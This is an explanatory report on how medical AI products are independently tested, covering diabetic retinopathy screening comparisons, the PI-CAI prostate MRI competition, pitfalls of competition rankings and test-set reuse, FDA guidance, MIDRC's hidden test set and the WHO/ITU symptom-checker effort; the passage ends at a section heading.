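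The FDA cleared EyeArt, from the California company Eyenuk, under this regulation in August 2020 (letter in Innolitics' *K200667*, 2020). It cleared AEYE-DS in November 2022 (letter in Innolitics' *K221183*, 2022). In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, report three trials of the system in more than 1,200 patients.

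These studies are demanding, but nobody can use them to rank the products. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in its own trial, which had different patients from the IDx-DR trial.

### Seven anonymous programs on veterans' photographs

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues ran seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta had screened these patients between 2006 and 2018. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five took part: Eyenuk, Airdoc, Retina-AI Health, Retmarker and OphtAI. IDx, Google and Microsoft were among the 18 that did not. Each participant sent locked software on a computer with no internet connection. By agreement, the researchers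 published the results under the letters A to G without naming the products.

The VA refers patients who have any retinopathy or whose pictures are unreadable. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7% when measured against the original grades from VA staff. Those grades contain errors, so the team also had specialists regrade 735 visits. On these visits, the VA graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only program G showed no statistically significant difference from the VA graders on either measure. Programs E and F had higher sensitivity, at 92.7% each, but lower specificity.

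The 95% intervals that Lee and colleagues give for the graders' figures are too narrow, at about 1.4 points each way. That margin is the size of one standard error for all 735 visits. A 95% interval for sensitivity, based on the roughly 340 visits that needed referral, would extend about 4 points each way. The comparisons between programs and graders use paired readings and do not depend on these intervals.

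The most worrying result concerned proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Program A detected only 74.4% of these cases, or 32 of 43. The VA graders caught all 43 from the same pictures, so the program's maker could not blame unusually difficult pictures for the 11 missed cases, as it could have in a separate trial. If the software and the graders were equally sensitive, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times.

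All seven programs had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere. One had FDA approval, and it must have been Eyenuk's, since the only other approved product then was IDx-DR. Because the results were anonymous, readers could learn that a program already on the market missed a quarter of the most dangerous cases, but they couldn't tell which program it was.

The referral rule explains some of the poor scores. Many health systems refer only patients with moderate retinopathy or worse, and software set to that level would miss mild cases by design. The companies knew the VA's rule in advance and had a chance to adjust their software. When Lee and colleagues counted only moderate or worse disease, E, F and G were about as sensitive as the graders, but A, B and C were still significantly less sensitive.

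Photography made a difference too. Atlanta's staff routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils and retook poor pictures, and 2.5% of visits there had unreadable images. In Seattle, where staff did not routinely use drops, 16.2% did. The programs generally did better in Atlanta, though the two hospitals' patients also differed in race and disease severity.

### Eight named products in London

The London study was larger and named the products. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (November 2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues used 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits to a screening program in North East London in 2021 and 2022. They invited 25 companies to submit software within 15 months, and eight took part. The software ran on a secure server, and the companies never had access to the human grades.

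England refers patients with at least moderate retinopathy or with maculopathy (damage near the center of the retina). The researchers wanted to know whether software could do the first reading and leave only the suspicious visits to human graders. They used the final human grade as the reference standard and counted technical failures as positive results, since a person would have to look at those pictures anyway.

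| Product | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | Visits flagged without referable disease | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
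| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

MONA would save the graders more than three quarters of their work but miss about 3,900 of the 24,479 referable cases. Nearly all of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy. NEC would miss about 320 cases but save the graders only about a quarter of their work. Other comparisons are simpler. For example, EyeArt detected more disease than Eyecheckup AI, with far fewer false alarms.

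English human graders must have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Only Remidio met both standards in this test, with 87.0% and 80.9%. Rudnicka and colleagues reasonably do not insist on the specificity standard, because a false alarm in their scheme leads to a human grader reading the images rather than to a hospital visit.

The thresholds still complicate the ranking, because the software flagged any retinopathy, whereas England refers patients only for more serious disease. EyeArt flagged 84.5% of visits with mild retinopathy and no maculopathy, all of which count as false alarms here, but only 26.4% of visits with no retinopathy. This may help explain why its specificity was about 60% in London but 88% in its own trial, which used a different definition of disease. The table compares the products at one setting each, but buyers of six of the eight could choose a second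 setting for more severe disease, which gave fewer false alarms but detected less referable disease.

Proliferative retinopathy is rare, so the London study's size is a large advantage. The IDx-DR software detected all 16 cases in its trial, but with so few patients its true sensitivity could have been as low as 79%. The London study included 1,978 visits by patients with the condition, enough to estimate each product's sensitivity to within about a percentage point and to compare ethnic groups.

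For moderate or worse retinopathy, sensitivity usually differed by less than 2 points between groups of patients, and Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic bias by ethnicity. Sensitivity varied more for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker detected 87.6% and 80.3%. False alarm rates also differed, though not always in the same direction. EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients' visits without referable disease and 35.8% of White patients', while DRISTi flagged 37.8% and 54.4%. A single average for each product would have hidden these differences, and most company trials are too small to measure them.

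### What stored photographs leave out

In the IDx-DR trial, about 35% of participants needed at least one retry, and 23.6% needed eye drops before the software gave a result. Whether a clinic can use the product depends on this interaction between operator and software. A test on stored photographs cannot include it, because the operator can't retake the photographs or give the patient eye drops.

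The London results suggest that this omission is serious for some products. Their sensitivity fell when Rudnicka and colleagues added the visits whose pictures the graders had found unreadable. The size of the fall implies that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits and MONA only a little over a third. The software reported no disease for the rest, using pictures that trained people could not interpret. MONA may have been able to read some of them, but a screening service would want those patients examined. A live trial could show whether the software would have prompted staff to take another picture.

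The trial also had better reference answers. The retinal scan found swelling at the center of the retina in 19 people, and the reading center had identified only 6 of them from photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. The London and VA graders worked mainly from photographs, so if they and the software missed the same swelling, the test would count the software's result as correct.

Human labels can also make software look worse than it is. In London, only 10% of the visits that the first grader considered free of retinopathy went to a second grader, so if software found disease that the first grader had missed, it would usually be counted as a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of mild retinopathy and 2–4% of referable cases. Because every product was scored against the same labels, such errors should distort the ranking less than the absolute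 scores.

None of these studies measured whether screening with the software prevented blindness. Rudnicka and colleagues checked how graders had handled the cases that the products missed. Among patients with good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 urgent referrals for retinopathy. The local program would have monitored most of the other missed cases with further imaging instead of sending the patients to a hospital.

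### Companies that stay away

Both comparisons included only companies that volunteered. In London, 17 companies did not take part, including Google and Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx). Airdoc and Retina-AI Health had joined the anonymous US study but not the London one, which named its participants. Rudnicka and colleagues did not record reasons, but they suggest that some companies may have feared poor results and that those who joined may have trained their software on similar patients. Either would make the eight participants look better than the market as a whole. Comparisons between participants are still valid, but they give buyers no information about the absent products.

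A company may also have a good reason to decline to take part. The FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018 for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400, and the VA had used a different Topcon model. Running the software on the VA's images would have tested it outside its intended use. Grzybowski and Brona (2021) ran IDx-DR and Retinalyze on the same patients' images in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*. But their sample was small and deliberately unrepresentative, so their results cannot make up for IDx-DR's absence from the VA comparison.

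In the US study, which kept companies anonymous, 22% of those invited agreed to take part, compared with 32% in the London study, which named them. The studies took place years apart, and access to a national health service may have been a stronger attraction in London. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that anonymity persuades more companies to join, and hiding names made the US results much less useful to buyers.

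### A proposal to license general-purpose models

A more radical idea would take some eye-screening AI out of device regulation. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, suggest that US state medical boards might one day license a general-purpose model for a single task, much as they license physician assistants. A developer would fix the model's instructions, inputs and threshold, and have to prove its accuracy on that task. The model would assist a clinician, and the developer would probably be liable for its errors.

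They point out that boards license doctors based on training and examinations, without measuring how accurately each doctor detects retinopathy. They also argue that complex device regulation has slowed the adoption of useful AI. They object to their own idea because it might hold software to the standard of an average clinician when a purpose-built device could do better. They call the proposal speculative and do not endorse it outright.

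Hunt and colleagues' experiment gives it little support. In February 2025 they tested four models from OpenAI, xAI and Google on Messidor-2, a public set of images from 874 examinations. The best, GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. At a sensitivity of 88%, its specificity was 63%. These results may overstate its accuracy, because the images and answers were public and could have been in its training data. They also set the threshold on the same images they used to report the result, which the locked IDx-DR trial did not allow. However, developers have since replaced all four models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

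Abràmoff led the IDx-DR trial, and the company appears among the affiliations of that paper's authors. A maker of purpose-built software benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate and face the same costly requirements. Licensing, however, would work against that interest by giving competitors another way into the market. The bigger weakness of licensing is practical, because medical boards would need someone to test each model and retest it after every update, and licensing would not provide the patients, photographs or reference grades.

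### Buying software on the results

No screening program is yet known to choose its software by such a comparison. Scotland has used automated grading since 2011, but with an older program that follows hand-written rules. According to Healthcare Management's *World-first platform determines whether AI algorithms are fit for NHS use*, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) selects algorithms mainly on cost-effectiveness and on whether they match human performance. In Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, the leader of the London study still treats NHS-wide use of such software as a future step.

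The comparisons already give buyers much of the information they would need. Lee and colleagues calculated that the three programs that matched VA graders on moderate or worse disease would break even at about $15 to $18 per visit if they replaced readings by ophthalmologists, or $8 to $9 if they replaced readings by optometrists. Rudnicka and colleagues propose a safety rule under which buyers would look at the lower end of the confidence interval for severe disease in each group of patients, alongside the standard for human graders.

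Unlike researchers, a large buyer could also require every bidder to take part in a shared test. England's program screens more than two million people a year, so few companies would want to be excluded. The program could publish its referral threshold in advance, test every bidder's system on the same stored images, and then try the best two or three in ordinary clinics, where staff can retake a bad picture.

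## Medical image competitions and hidden test sets

Most of the companies invited to the eye-screening comparisons did not take part, but many developers enter competitions. More than 1,500 teams entered a Radiological Society of North America competition on finding breast cancer in mammograms, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Top AI models show high accuracy in breast cancer screening* (2025). The organizers of an imaging competition typically publish some images for training, keep others hidden for testing and rank the entries by score. A buyer or regulator reading the ranking needs to know how much of the winner's lead would hold on new patients.

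### How PI-CAI ran

PI-CAI, a prostate cancer competition that opened in 2022, was more careful than most. Each entry was software that had to predict from an MRI scan whether a man had clinically significant cancer, defined as grade group 2 or higher on pathologists' five-group scale, and mark where it was. The software also received the man's age, prostate volume and level of PSA, a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer. The organizers, at four centers in the Netherlands and Norway, gathered 10,207 examinations of 9,129 men and divided them into four sets, described on the competition's website.

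| Set | Examinations | Who could see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,500 | Anyone | Developing models |
| Private training | 7,607 | Organizers | Retraining the five best entries |
| Hidden tuning | 100 | Organizers | Live leaderboard during development |
| Hidden test | 1,000 | Organizers | Choosing the top five, the final ranking and the comparison with radiologists |

PI-CAI's *Phases and Rules* sets out the procedure. For seven months, teams submitted finished programs, which the organizers ran without an internet connection, so nobody could look at the hidden images or alter a program's answers. The organizers scored each submission on the 100 tuning cases. Every team then chose one entry for the 1,000 test cases. The five best teams handed over their training code, and the organizers retrained the teams' models on all 9,107 training examinations and tested them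 again. Teams had to compete under their real names. Companies that did not want a prize could test a product without publishing it.

A French team from Guerbet, a medical imaging company, came first. Its final score on PI-CAI's leaderboard was 0.814, the average of its AUROC (0.934) and its average precision (0.693). The AUROC measured how well the model identified which men had cancer, and the average precision measured how well it marked tumors in the right place with few false marks.

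The organizers took particular care over the reference standard. Men with a clean scan rarely have a biopsy, so if the scan missed a cancer, the man would be wrongly recorded as healthy. To reduce this problem, they drew up to 40% of the hidden cases from a study in which even men with clean scans had biopsies. They also required at least three years of follow-up for every man they counted as free of significant cancer. However, they left out cases in which a biopsy had found something they could not locate on the scan, which probably removed some of the hardest cancers.

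### The comparison with radiologists

The organizers combined the five retrained models into one system by averaging their outputs. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared it with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 of the test examinations, 133 of which showed significant cancer. Each radiologist read about 100 of the 400 examinations. The system had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists.

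Radiologists grade suspicion of cancer on a scale from 1 to 5 called PI-RADS. When a grade of 3 or more counted as positive, the 62 readers averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity. At the same specificity, the system detected 6.8% more cancers (eight or nine of the 133). At the same sensitivity, it halved the false alarms among the 267 men without significant cancer, from about 113 to 56.

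The radiologists who had originally read these scans in their hospitals were much harder to beat. Their readings of all 1,000 test cases had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 69.0%. At the same sensitivity, the system's specificity was 68.9%. Saha and colleagues tested whether the system was non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than 5 percentage points. They write in their abstract that they did not confirm this, but the confidence interval they report extends only to 4 points worse, which is within the margin and would normally confirm non-inferiority. Their conclusion that the system was "comparable to the standard of care" is consistent with these results.

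The original radiologists could consult colleagues and the patient's history, while the 62 readers worked in an online viewer instead of at their own workstations, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging (2024) mentions. The original readings also had an unfair advantage, because those readings helped decide who had a biopsy. Still, the system clearly outperformed the 62 readers when they were working with less help than usual.

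In both comparisons, the researchers used the test cases to set the system's threshold so that it matched the radiologists. A hospital would have to fix the threshold in advance. The best entries in the 2019 sepsis challenge failed under that condition at a hospital that had supplied none of their training data. PI-CAI did little to test for this kind of failure. Three of its four test centers had also supplied training data, and one manufacturer's scanners produced more than 93% of the scans.

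Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, acknowledge that the study did not establish how the system would perform elsewhere. They plan to test a successor, based on the winning entry alone, on 2,010 examinations from 20 cities in 12 countries, none of which supplied its training data. The successor takes 4 to 7 minutes per examination, whereas the combined system took about 30. Between a third and two thirds of the men in each new group have neither a biopsy nor follow-up, so for many of them nobody knows whether the diagnosis made in ordinary care was right. The researchers will therefore measure how often the model agrees with that diagnosis.

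### Rankings that depend on the scoring

Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) published the most thorough study of competition rankings, *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. They collected the public data on the 150 biomedical imaging competitions held up to 2016. They also tried different ways of ranking the entries in 2015 competitions on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumor). An entry's rank often depended on the measure, the method of combining scores, the test cases and the experts who had drawn the reference outlines. Organizers had also often left out details needed to interpret or repeat the competition.

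An invented example shows how two reasonable measures can disagree. A scan contains a tumor of 1,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image) and a second tumor of 20 voxels. Model A outlines the large tumor perfectly and misses the small one. Model B finds both but outlines only 900 voxels of the large one. A common measure of segmentation is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the model's outline + size of the reference outline)

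Model A scores 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,020) = 0.99, and model B scores 2 × 920 / (920 + 1,020) = 0.95. Model A wins by this measure, although it missed a tumor. If the organizers had counted the tumors each model found, model B would have won two to one. A doctor deciding whether the cancer has spread would want model B, though a surgeon planning an operation might care about the exact outline.

Combining the scores raises a similar problem. Suppose model A has Dice scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 on three scans, and model B scores 0.85 on all three. If organizers average the scores, B wins with 0.85 against 0.70. If they rank the models on each scan and average the ranks, A wins because it did better on two of the three scans. Neither method is wrong, but an organizer who tries both before publishing can choose the winner.

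In *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a consortium of more than 70 experts advises on how to choose measures. Users start from the clinical problem and the properties of the data, then follow the guidance to find suitable measures and avoid known pitfalls. In the example, they would take into account that one of the tumors is tiny and that missing it is serious. Organizers who follow such guidance and publish their choice in advance can no longer pick a measure to suit a favored entry. They still have to decide what a clinician needs, and the ranking can still depend on which patients are in the test set.

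PI-CAI's results suggest how much the number of test cases matters. The winning model was only ninth on the tuning leaderboard, with an AUROC of 0.900 (95% interval 0.836 to 0.954). The interval is that wide because the tuning set has only 100 cases. On the 1,000 test cases, it runs from 0.918 to 0.950. The two leaderboards do not have the same entrants, and some of the models ranked above the winner on the tuning set may have been better, but 100 cases were too few to show it.

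### The best of 50 equally good models

A ranking also flatters whoever comes first. Suppose 50 teams enter models that are all correct for 85% of patients, and each makes independent errors on the same 400 test cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The largest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore

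0.85 + 2.25 × 0.018 = 0.89

The winner's score would overstate its true accuracy by 4 points, and on 400 new patients it would on average fall back to 85%. This gap grows slowly as more models enter. With 1,500 equally good models, the expected best score is 91%. Larger test sets shrink the gap, but the organizers would need about 6,450 cases to bring its expected size down to 1 point with 50 models.

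In practice, the errors are not independent, because some scans are hard for every model. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, the expected best score becomes

0.85 + 2.25 × 0.018 × √(1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5 this is 87.8%, and with 0.7 it is 87.2%. The two invented models tested on the same 400 patients at the start had a correlation of about 0.7, which is plausible for models trained on the same public images. The correlation reduces the winner's expected advantage because the scores tend to rise and fall together, but it does not make any single score more accurate. If the 400 cases are easy, every model looks good, and with a correlation of 0.7 all the scores can easily be 3 points too high or too low.

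Shared errors make the ranking more trustworthy. Suppose one of the 50 models is better than the rest, with a true accuracy of 87%. If the models' errors are independent, it has about a one in seven chance of finishing first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, its chance rises to about 43%. Even then, the best model finishes first less than half the time, so a hospital may reasonably choose among the leaders of a close ranking by price or ease of use.

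This effect may have favored the models in PI-CAI, because the organizers used the same 1,000 cases to choose the top five models and then to compare them with radiologists, who had not been selected for doing well on those cases. The effect was probably small. The winner's AUROC had a standard error of about 0.008 on the test set. Imaging Technology News reports that more than 320 teams took part, and even if all of them had entered equally good models with independent errors, the best would have gained only about 0.024 by luck. The system's lead over the 62 radiologists was 0.05, so luck cannot explain all of it, though it could explain a lead of 0.02, the smallest compatible with the data. Using a second hidden set only for the comparison would have removed this doubt.

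### What each returned score reveals

Luck of this kind affects even a competition in which every team gets one attempt. A second problem arises when developers test repeatedly on the same cases, because they can learn something about the answers from each score. In an extreme case, a developer who submits a list of answers could change one at a time and see whether the score rises. With 400 cases, the developer would know every correct answer after 400 submissions. Teams that submit software for hidden images cannot do this directly, but they can unintentionally gain some of the same advantage.

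Suppose a developer with a model that is 85% accurate tries ten changes, each of which would correct as many errors as it introduces in new patients. On a test set of 400, each change alters about 20 answers, and some changes raise the score by chance. If the developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, it rises by roughly 3 points over the ten attempts, while the true accuracy stays at 85%. The developer has done nothing dishonest and may believe that the model has improved.

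In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) used simulations to show that this happens even when developers receive only one overall score. In later work (code public as *ThresholdoutAUC*), Gossmann and other researchers put five kinds of model through 30 rounds of modification and testing on one fixed dataset. The FDA's page on methods for testing AI devices that change over time shows that the measured AUROC rose well above the true one.

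The remedy they studied is called Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues (2015) analyzed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It returns less information than an ordinary score:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program calculates its score on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the model has not overfitted much.
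3. If they are far apart, the program returns the hidden score with a small random error added.
4. The program allows only a limited number of answers of the second kind, after which the test set needs replacing.

With a threshold of 0.03, for example, the program would return 0.90 for a model that scored 0.90 in training and 0.89 on the hidden data. If the model scored 0.84 on the hidden data, the program might return 0.85 or 0.83. The program also adds a random error to the threshold, so a developer cannot find the hidden score by probing for the point at which the answers change. In the simulations, the program greatly reduced the overfitting but made the scores slightly less certain. This seems acceptable, since a difference small enough for the noise to hide is usually too small for the test set to establish anyway.

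Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, reduce the feedback to a single yes or no for each update a company makes to its product. Even these answers reveal something about the test data, which the company can use to plan its next update. With ten updates, the possible sequences of answers lead to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different tests. The simplest way to limit the risk of ever approving a bad update to 5% is to divide the 5% equally among these tests. Each update would then have to pass at a significance level of about 0.00005, which many real improvements would fail on a test set of ordinary size. The researchers, four of whom worked at the FDA, instead transfer an approved update's share of the risk to later updates. They also take account of the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, these methods approved more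 of the good updates while still controlling the error rate.

These methods suit one company that updates one product. In a competition, hundreds of teams use the same test set and can read each other's results, so they would quickly reach any limit on answers. PI-CAI used simpler rules. Teams could learn freely from the 100 tuning cases, but each could submit only once a week, a limit the organizers raised in September 2022 to once a day per person. The 1,000 test cases were kept for a single final entry. Since the competition ended, teams have had to apply to the organizers and explain their project to get a score on those cases, a rule meant to prevent repeated submissions.

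### The FDA's advice to companies

The FDA has given advice on the same problem to makers of software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays and scans. In *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images* (2022), the FDA discourages companies from using test cases again and asks those that do to show that the reuse has not biased the results. The guidance is not binding. It recommends that a company

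- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time,
- retire images from outdated equipment or scanning methods,
- set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses any case,
- keep the developers away from the images and give them only summary results, and
- log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

The company should also report results separately for cases it has used before and for new ones. If a model detects 92% of tumors in the old cases and 85% in the new, its developers have probably tuned it to the old ones, although the gap could be due to chance if there are few new cases. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) adds that each study in which radiologists use the software should have new readers, because radiologists can also remember cases.

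The advice is sensible, but each company holds its own test data and enforces the rules on its own staff. The FDA has to rely on the company's log to learn how many versions failed before the one it sees. The guidance also recommends testing a new product and the older product it resembles on the same images, but notes that this may be impossible if a competitor owns the older one. An independent body that held the images could solve both problems, since it would know about every attempt and could run both products.

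### MIDRC's hidden fifth

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, or MIDRC, is the nearest thing to such a body in the United States. Three professional societies for radiologists and medical physicists lead it, the University of Chicago hosts it, and a federal research institute pays for it. It began in 2020 as a collection of images from covid-19 patients. According to *MIDRC-MetricTree*, which describes a tool for choosing performance measures, MIDRC's two main tasks besides developing such tools are publishing images for research and keeping a separate set hidden from the public, which is used for unbiased testing and to support regulatory approval.

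*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the center puts about 80% of its images in the open collection and 20% in the hidden one. It uses stratified sampling, in which a program groups patients by characteristics such as age, sex and race and then splits each group in the same proportion. A purely random split could by chance leave few elderly Black women, for instance, in the smaller set. The program assigns all of a patient's scans to the same set, starting when the patient's data arrive, as *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* describes.

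The hidden set grows over time, as the FDA recommends for test collections, because part of every new delivery goes into it. FDA staff worked with Baughan on the sampling method, and one of them, Berkman Sahiner, also worked on Thresholdout. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, an account of a competition on judging covid-19 severity from chest X-rays, describes the reserved images as intended for future use connected with the FDA.

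It is unclear which companies can have a product tested on the hidden set, on what terms, and whether any has used the results in an FDA submission. Even if one had, outsiders might not know, because public summaries of clearances often contain little detail about the test data. MIDRC has shown that an independent body can build and maintain a hidden test set, but not yet that regulators or companies will use one.

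The balanced division makes the hidden patients as similar as possible to the open ones, and both groups come from the same hospitals. Testing a model on the hidden images after training it on the open ones is therefore only an internal validation. MIDRC could offer a harder test by reserving all the images from a few hospitals, as the organizers of the 2019 sepsis challenge did with one hospital system.

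China's National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, a state laboratory that tests medical products, has built test collections of retinal photographs and chest CT scans for AI software. A laboratory this close to the regulator can require companies to take its test, which MIDRC cannot. But a compulsory test gives companies a strong reason to tune their products to it, so the value of the results depends on how often the laboratory replaces the cases and how much it tells companies about their failures.

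### Errors that nobody outside can find

Hiding a test set protects it from developers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels for errors. PI-CAI's organizers corrected errors in their training data before releasing it, and users found more afterward, one of the organizers told Computer Vision News (2022). The organizers now maintain the public labels openly and publish corrections. The 1,000 test cases had longer follow-up than the training cases, so their labels probably contain fewer errors, but outsiders can't verify this because the organizers will never release those labels.

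If 2% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model would score only 98%. Random errors should have little effect on the ranking, as in the London eye-screening study, but systematic errors can change it. If the same experts labeled the training and test data and tend to overlook one kind of small tumor, a model that has learned to overlook it will score higher than one that finds it.

Specialists working under a confidentiality agreement could recheck the labels in a hidden test set. Rechecking only the cases where most of the leading models disagree with the label would take the least work and find many errors. But it would correct only the errors that lower the models' scores, which would leave those scores too high. The specialists would also need to recheck a random sample of the other cases.

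The better solution is to publish test cases after retiring them. The FDA already wants companies to retire old images and limit how often they use each case. If whoever holds a hidden test set released its retired cases with their labels, anyone could check them and estimate how many errors remain in the cases still in use. MIDRC could do this because it keeps receiving new images. PI-CAI's hidden test set is harder to replace, since every man without cancer needs at least three years of follow-up. UNICORN, a later benchmark for general-purpose medical models, already reuses part of that set.

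## The WHO and ITU testing programme and US assurance laboratories

Two groups have tried to set up independent testing on a much larger scale than MIDRC. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, wanted a worldwide system for testing health AI, while a US coalition wanted a national network of laboratories. Both had official support and interest from dozens of companies, but neither got as far as its founders had planned.

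### A plan for worldwide tests

WHO and ITU ran a joint focus group from July 2018 to September 30, 2023, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*. ITU describes the group's two main goals as global guidelines for evaluating health AI and a platform for independent tests. The group's ITU terms of reference also committed it to testing candidate models and reporting the results.

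Wenzel (2019) outlined the process in a presentation, and ITU gave more detail in a call for participants:

1. Companies and researchers propose uses for AI, and the focus group selects the relevant ones.
2. A topic group for each use defines the task, including the format of the input and of the expected answer.
3. The topic group collects test data that developers have never seen, from different places, hospitals and measuring devices.
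4. The topic group agrees on the performance measures.
5. Developers submit their models. The focus group runs them on its own computers, one case at a time, and compares their answers with the correct ones.
6. The focus group reports the results. A separate working group on regulation was meant to make the tests relevant to regulators.

This design is sound, and data from many places would have avoided the 2019 sepsis challenge's reliance on a single new hospital system. Fraunhofer HHI (2019) reported that a first trial run, on microscope images of tissue, had taken place by mid-2019. The focus group eventually had 24 topic groups.

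### Making symptom checkers answer the same cases

A symptom checker is an app that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and how urgently they need care. According to ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (2023), the Berlin company Ada Health proposed a shared test for these apps in 2018, and one of its employees led the topic group from January 2019. Twenty-two companies joined the group, including Babylon, Baidu and Infermedica.

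Most of these companies already tested their own products, but their programs could not read each other's test cases. The group's doctors wrote one case in which a 21-year-old woman has had sharp, worsening pain in the lower right of her abdomen for about 12 hours, has vomited once, and has a temperature of 38.2°C. The expected answer is appendicitis and emergency care. One app might store the location as a detail of "abdominal pain", another might have a separate entry for pain in the lower right, and a third might have no way to record that the pain is getting worse.

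The group therefore began with ten symptoms and about ten abdominal conditions. A program generated 1,000 artificial cases from a simple medical model that all the participants knew. For the test, companies wrote toy programs that were unrelated to their products. The results below come from 100 of the cases.

| Toy program | Correct condition ranked first | Correct condition in top three | Correct urgency |
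|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, version 1.1 | 77% | 89% | 88% |
| Infermedica | 74% | 89% | 85% |
| Healthily | 74% | 87% | 74% |
| Random answers | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Ada, version 1.2 | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Ada, version 1.2, with cases in SNOMED | 56% | 76% | 85% |

These scores don't measure how well the real apps perform, and a lead of three cases in 100 could easily be luck. ITU also suspects an error in the scoring, because guessing among ten conditions should be right about 10% of the time, but the random program was right only 4% of the time.

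The last two rows are the most informative. To go beyond ten symptoms, the group needed a common vocabulary for everything a patient might report, and it chose SNOMED, an international collection of medical terms. The same Ada program ranked the correct condition first 23 percentage points less often when it received the cases in SNOMED, because details about the symptoms were not fully translated. The companies differed by only 3 points, so a ranking of real apps could depend more on how well each company had translated the vocabulary than on how well its app diagnosed patients. Translation would also be expensive, since the group estimated that realistic cases would need about 1,000 symptoms.

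Doctors did not always translate a case in the same way either. The group gave three cases to several doctors, who worked separately and then met to find out why their versions differed. The test also supplied all the symptoms at once, so even with perfect translations it could not show whether an app would ask the right questions to discover them, as it must in real use.

When the focus group closed, the topic group had a web tool for writing cases, instructions for doctors, software that could run a basic test and a specification of about 200 pages. But it had not collected a full set of test cases, measured how well doctors would do on them or tested any real products. Only three of the 22 companies were still active in 2023. Many had turned to other work during the covid-19 pandemic.

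In ITU's *Topic group "Symptom Assessment"* (2023), the group judged that the industry could specify and prepare the test, "But we must not run it". An Ada employee led the group, and Ada's toy program came first in the table. This hardly matters for toy programs, but if the group had tested real products on the market, Ada's competitors would have had good reason to object.

### The successor turns to guidance

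The topic group hoped that the Global Initiative on AI for Health would run the test. WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization had launched the initiative in July 2023, and WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes it as a long-term replacement for the focus group.

ITU (2025) reports that at the initiative's second meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, its evaluation group decided that it was "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools". It would instead give governments toolkits for doing their own evaluations. Six topic groups presented their work, none of them on symptom checkers. Several groups were still preparing benchmark data, and WHO mentions benchmarking work in areas such as tuberculosis detection and cervical cancer screening. The initiative has also published guidance on other matters, including WIPO's guide to intellectual property and a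 brief on traditional medicine that Nutrition Insight's *AI for Good Global Summit* covered.

A toolkit could help a health ministry that has never bought AI software ask for the right evidence. The evaluation group reasonably wants the toolkits to be adaptable so that poorer countries can use them, but the more each country adapts them, the harder the results will be to compare.

### A proposed network of US laboratories

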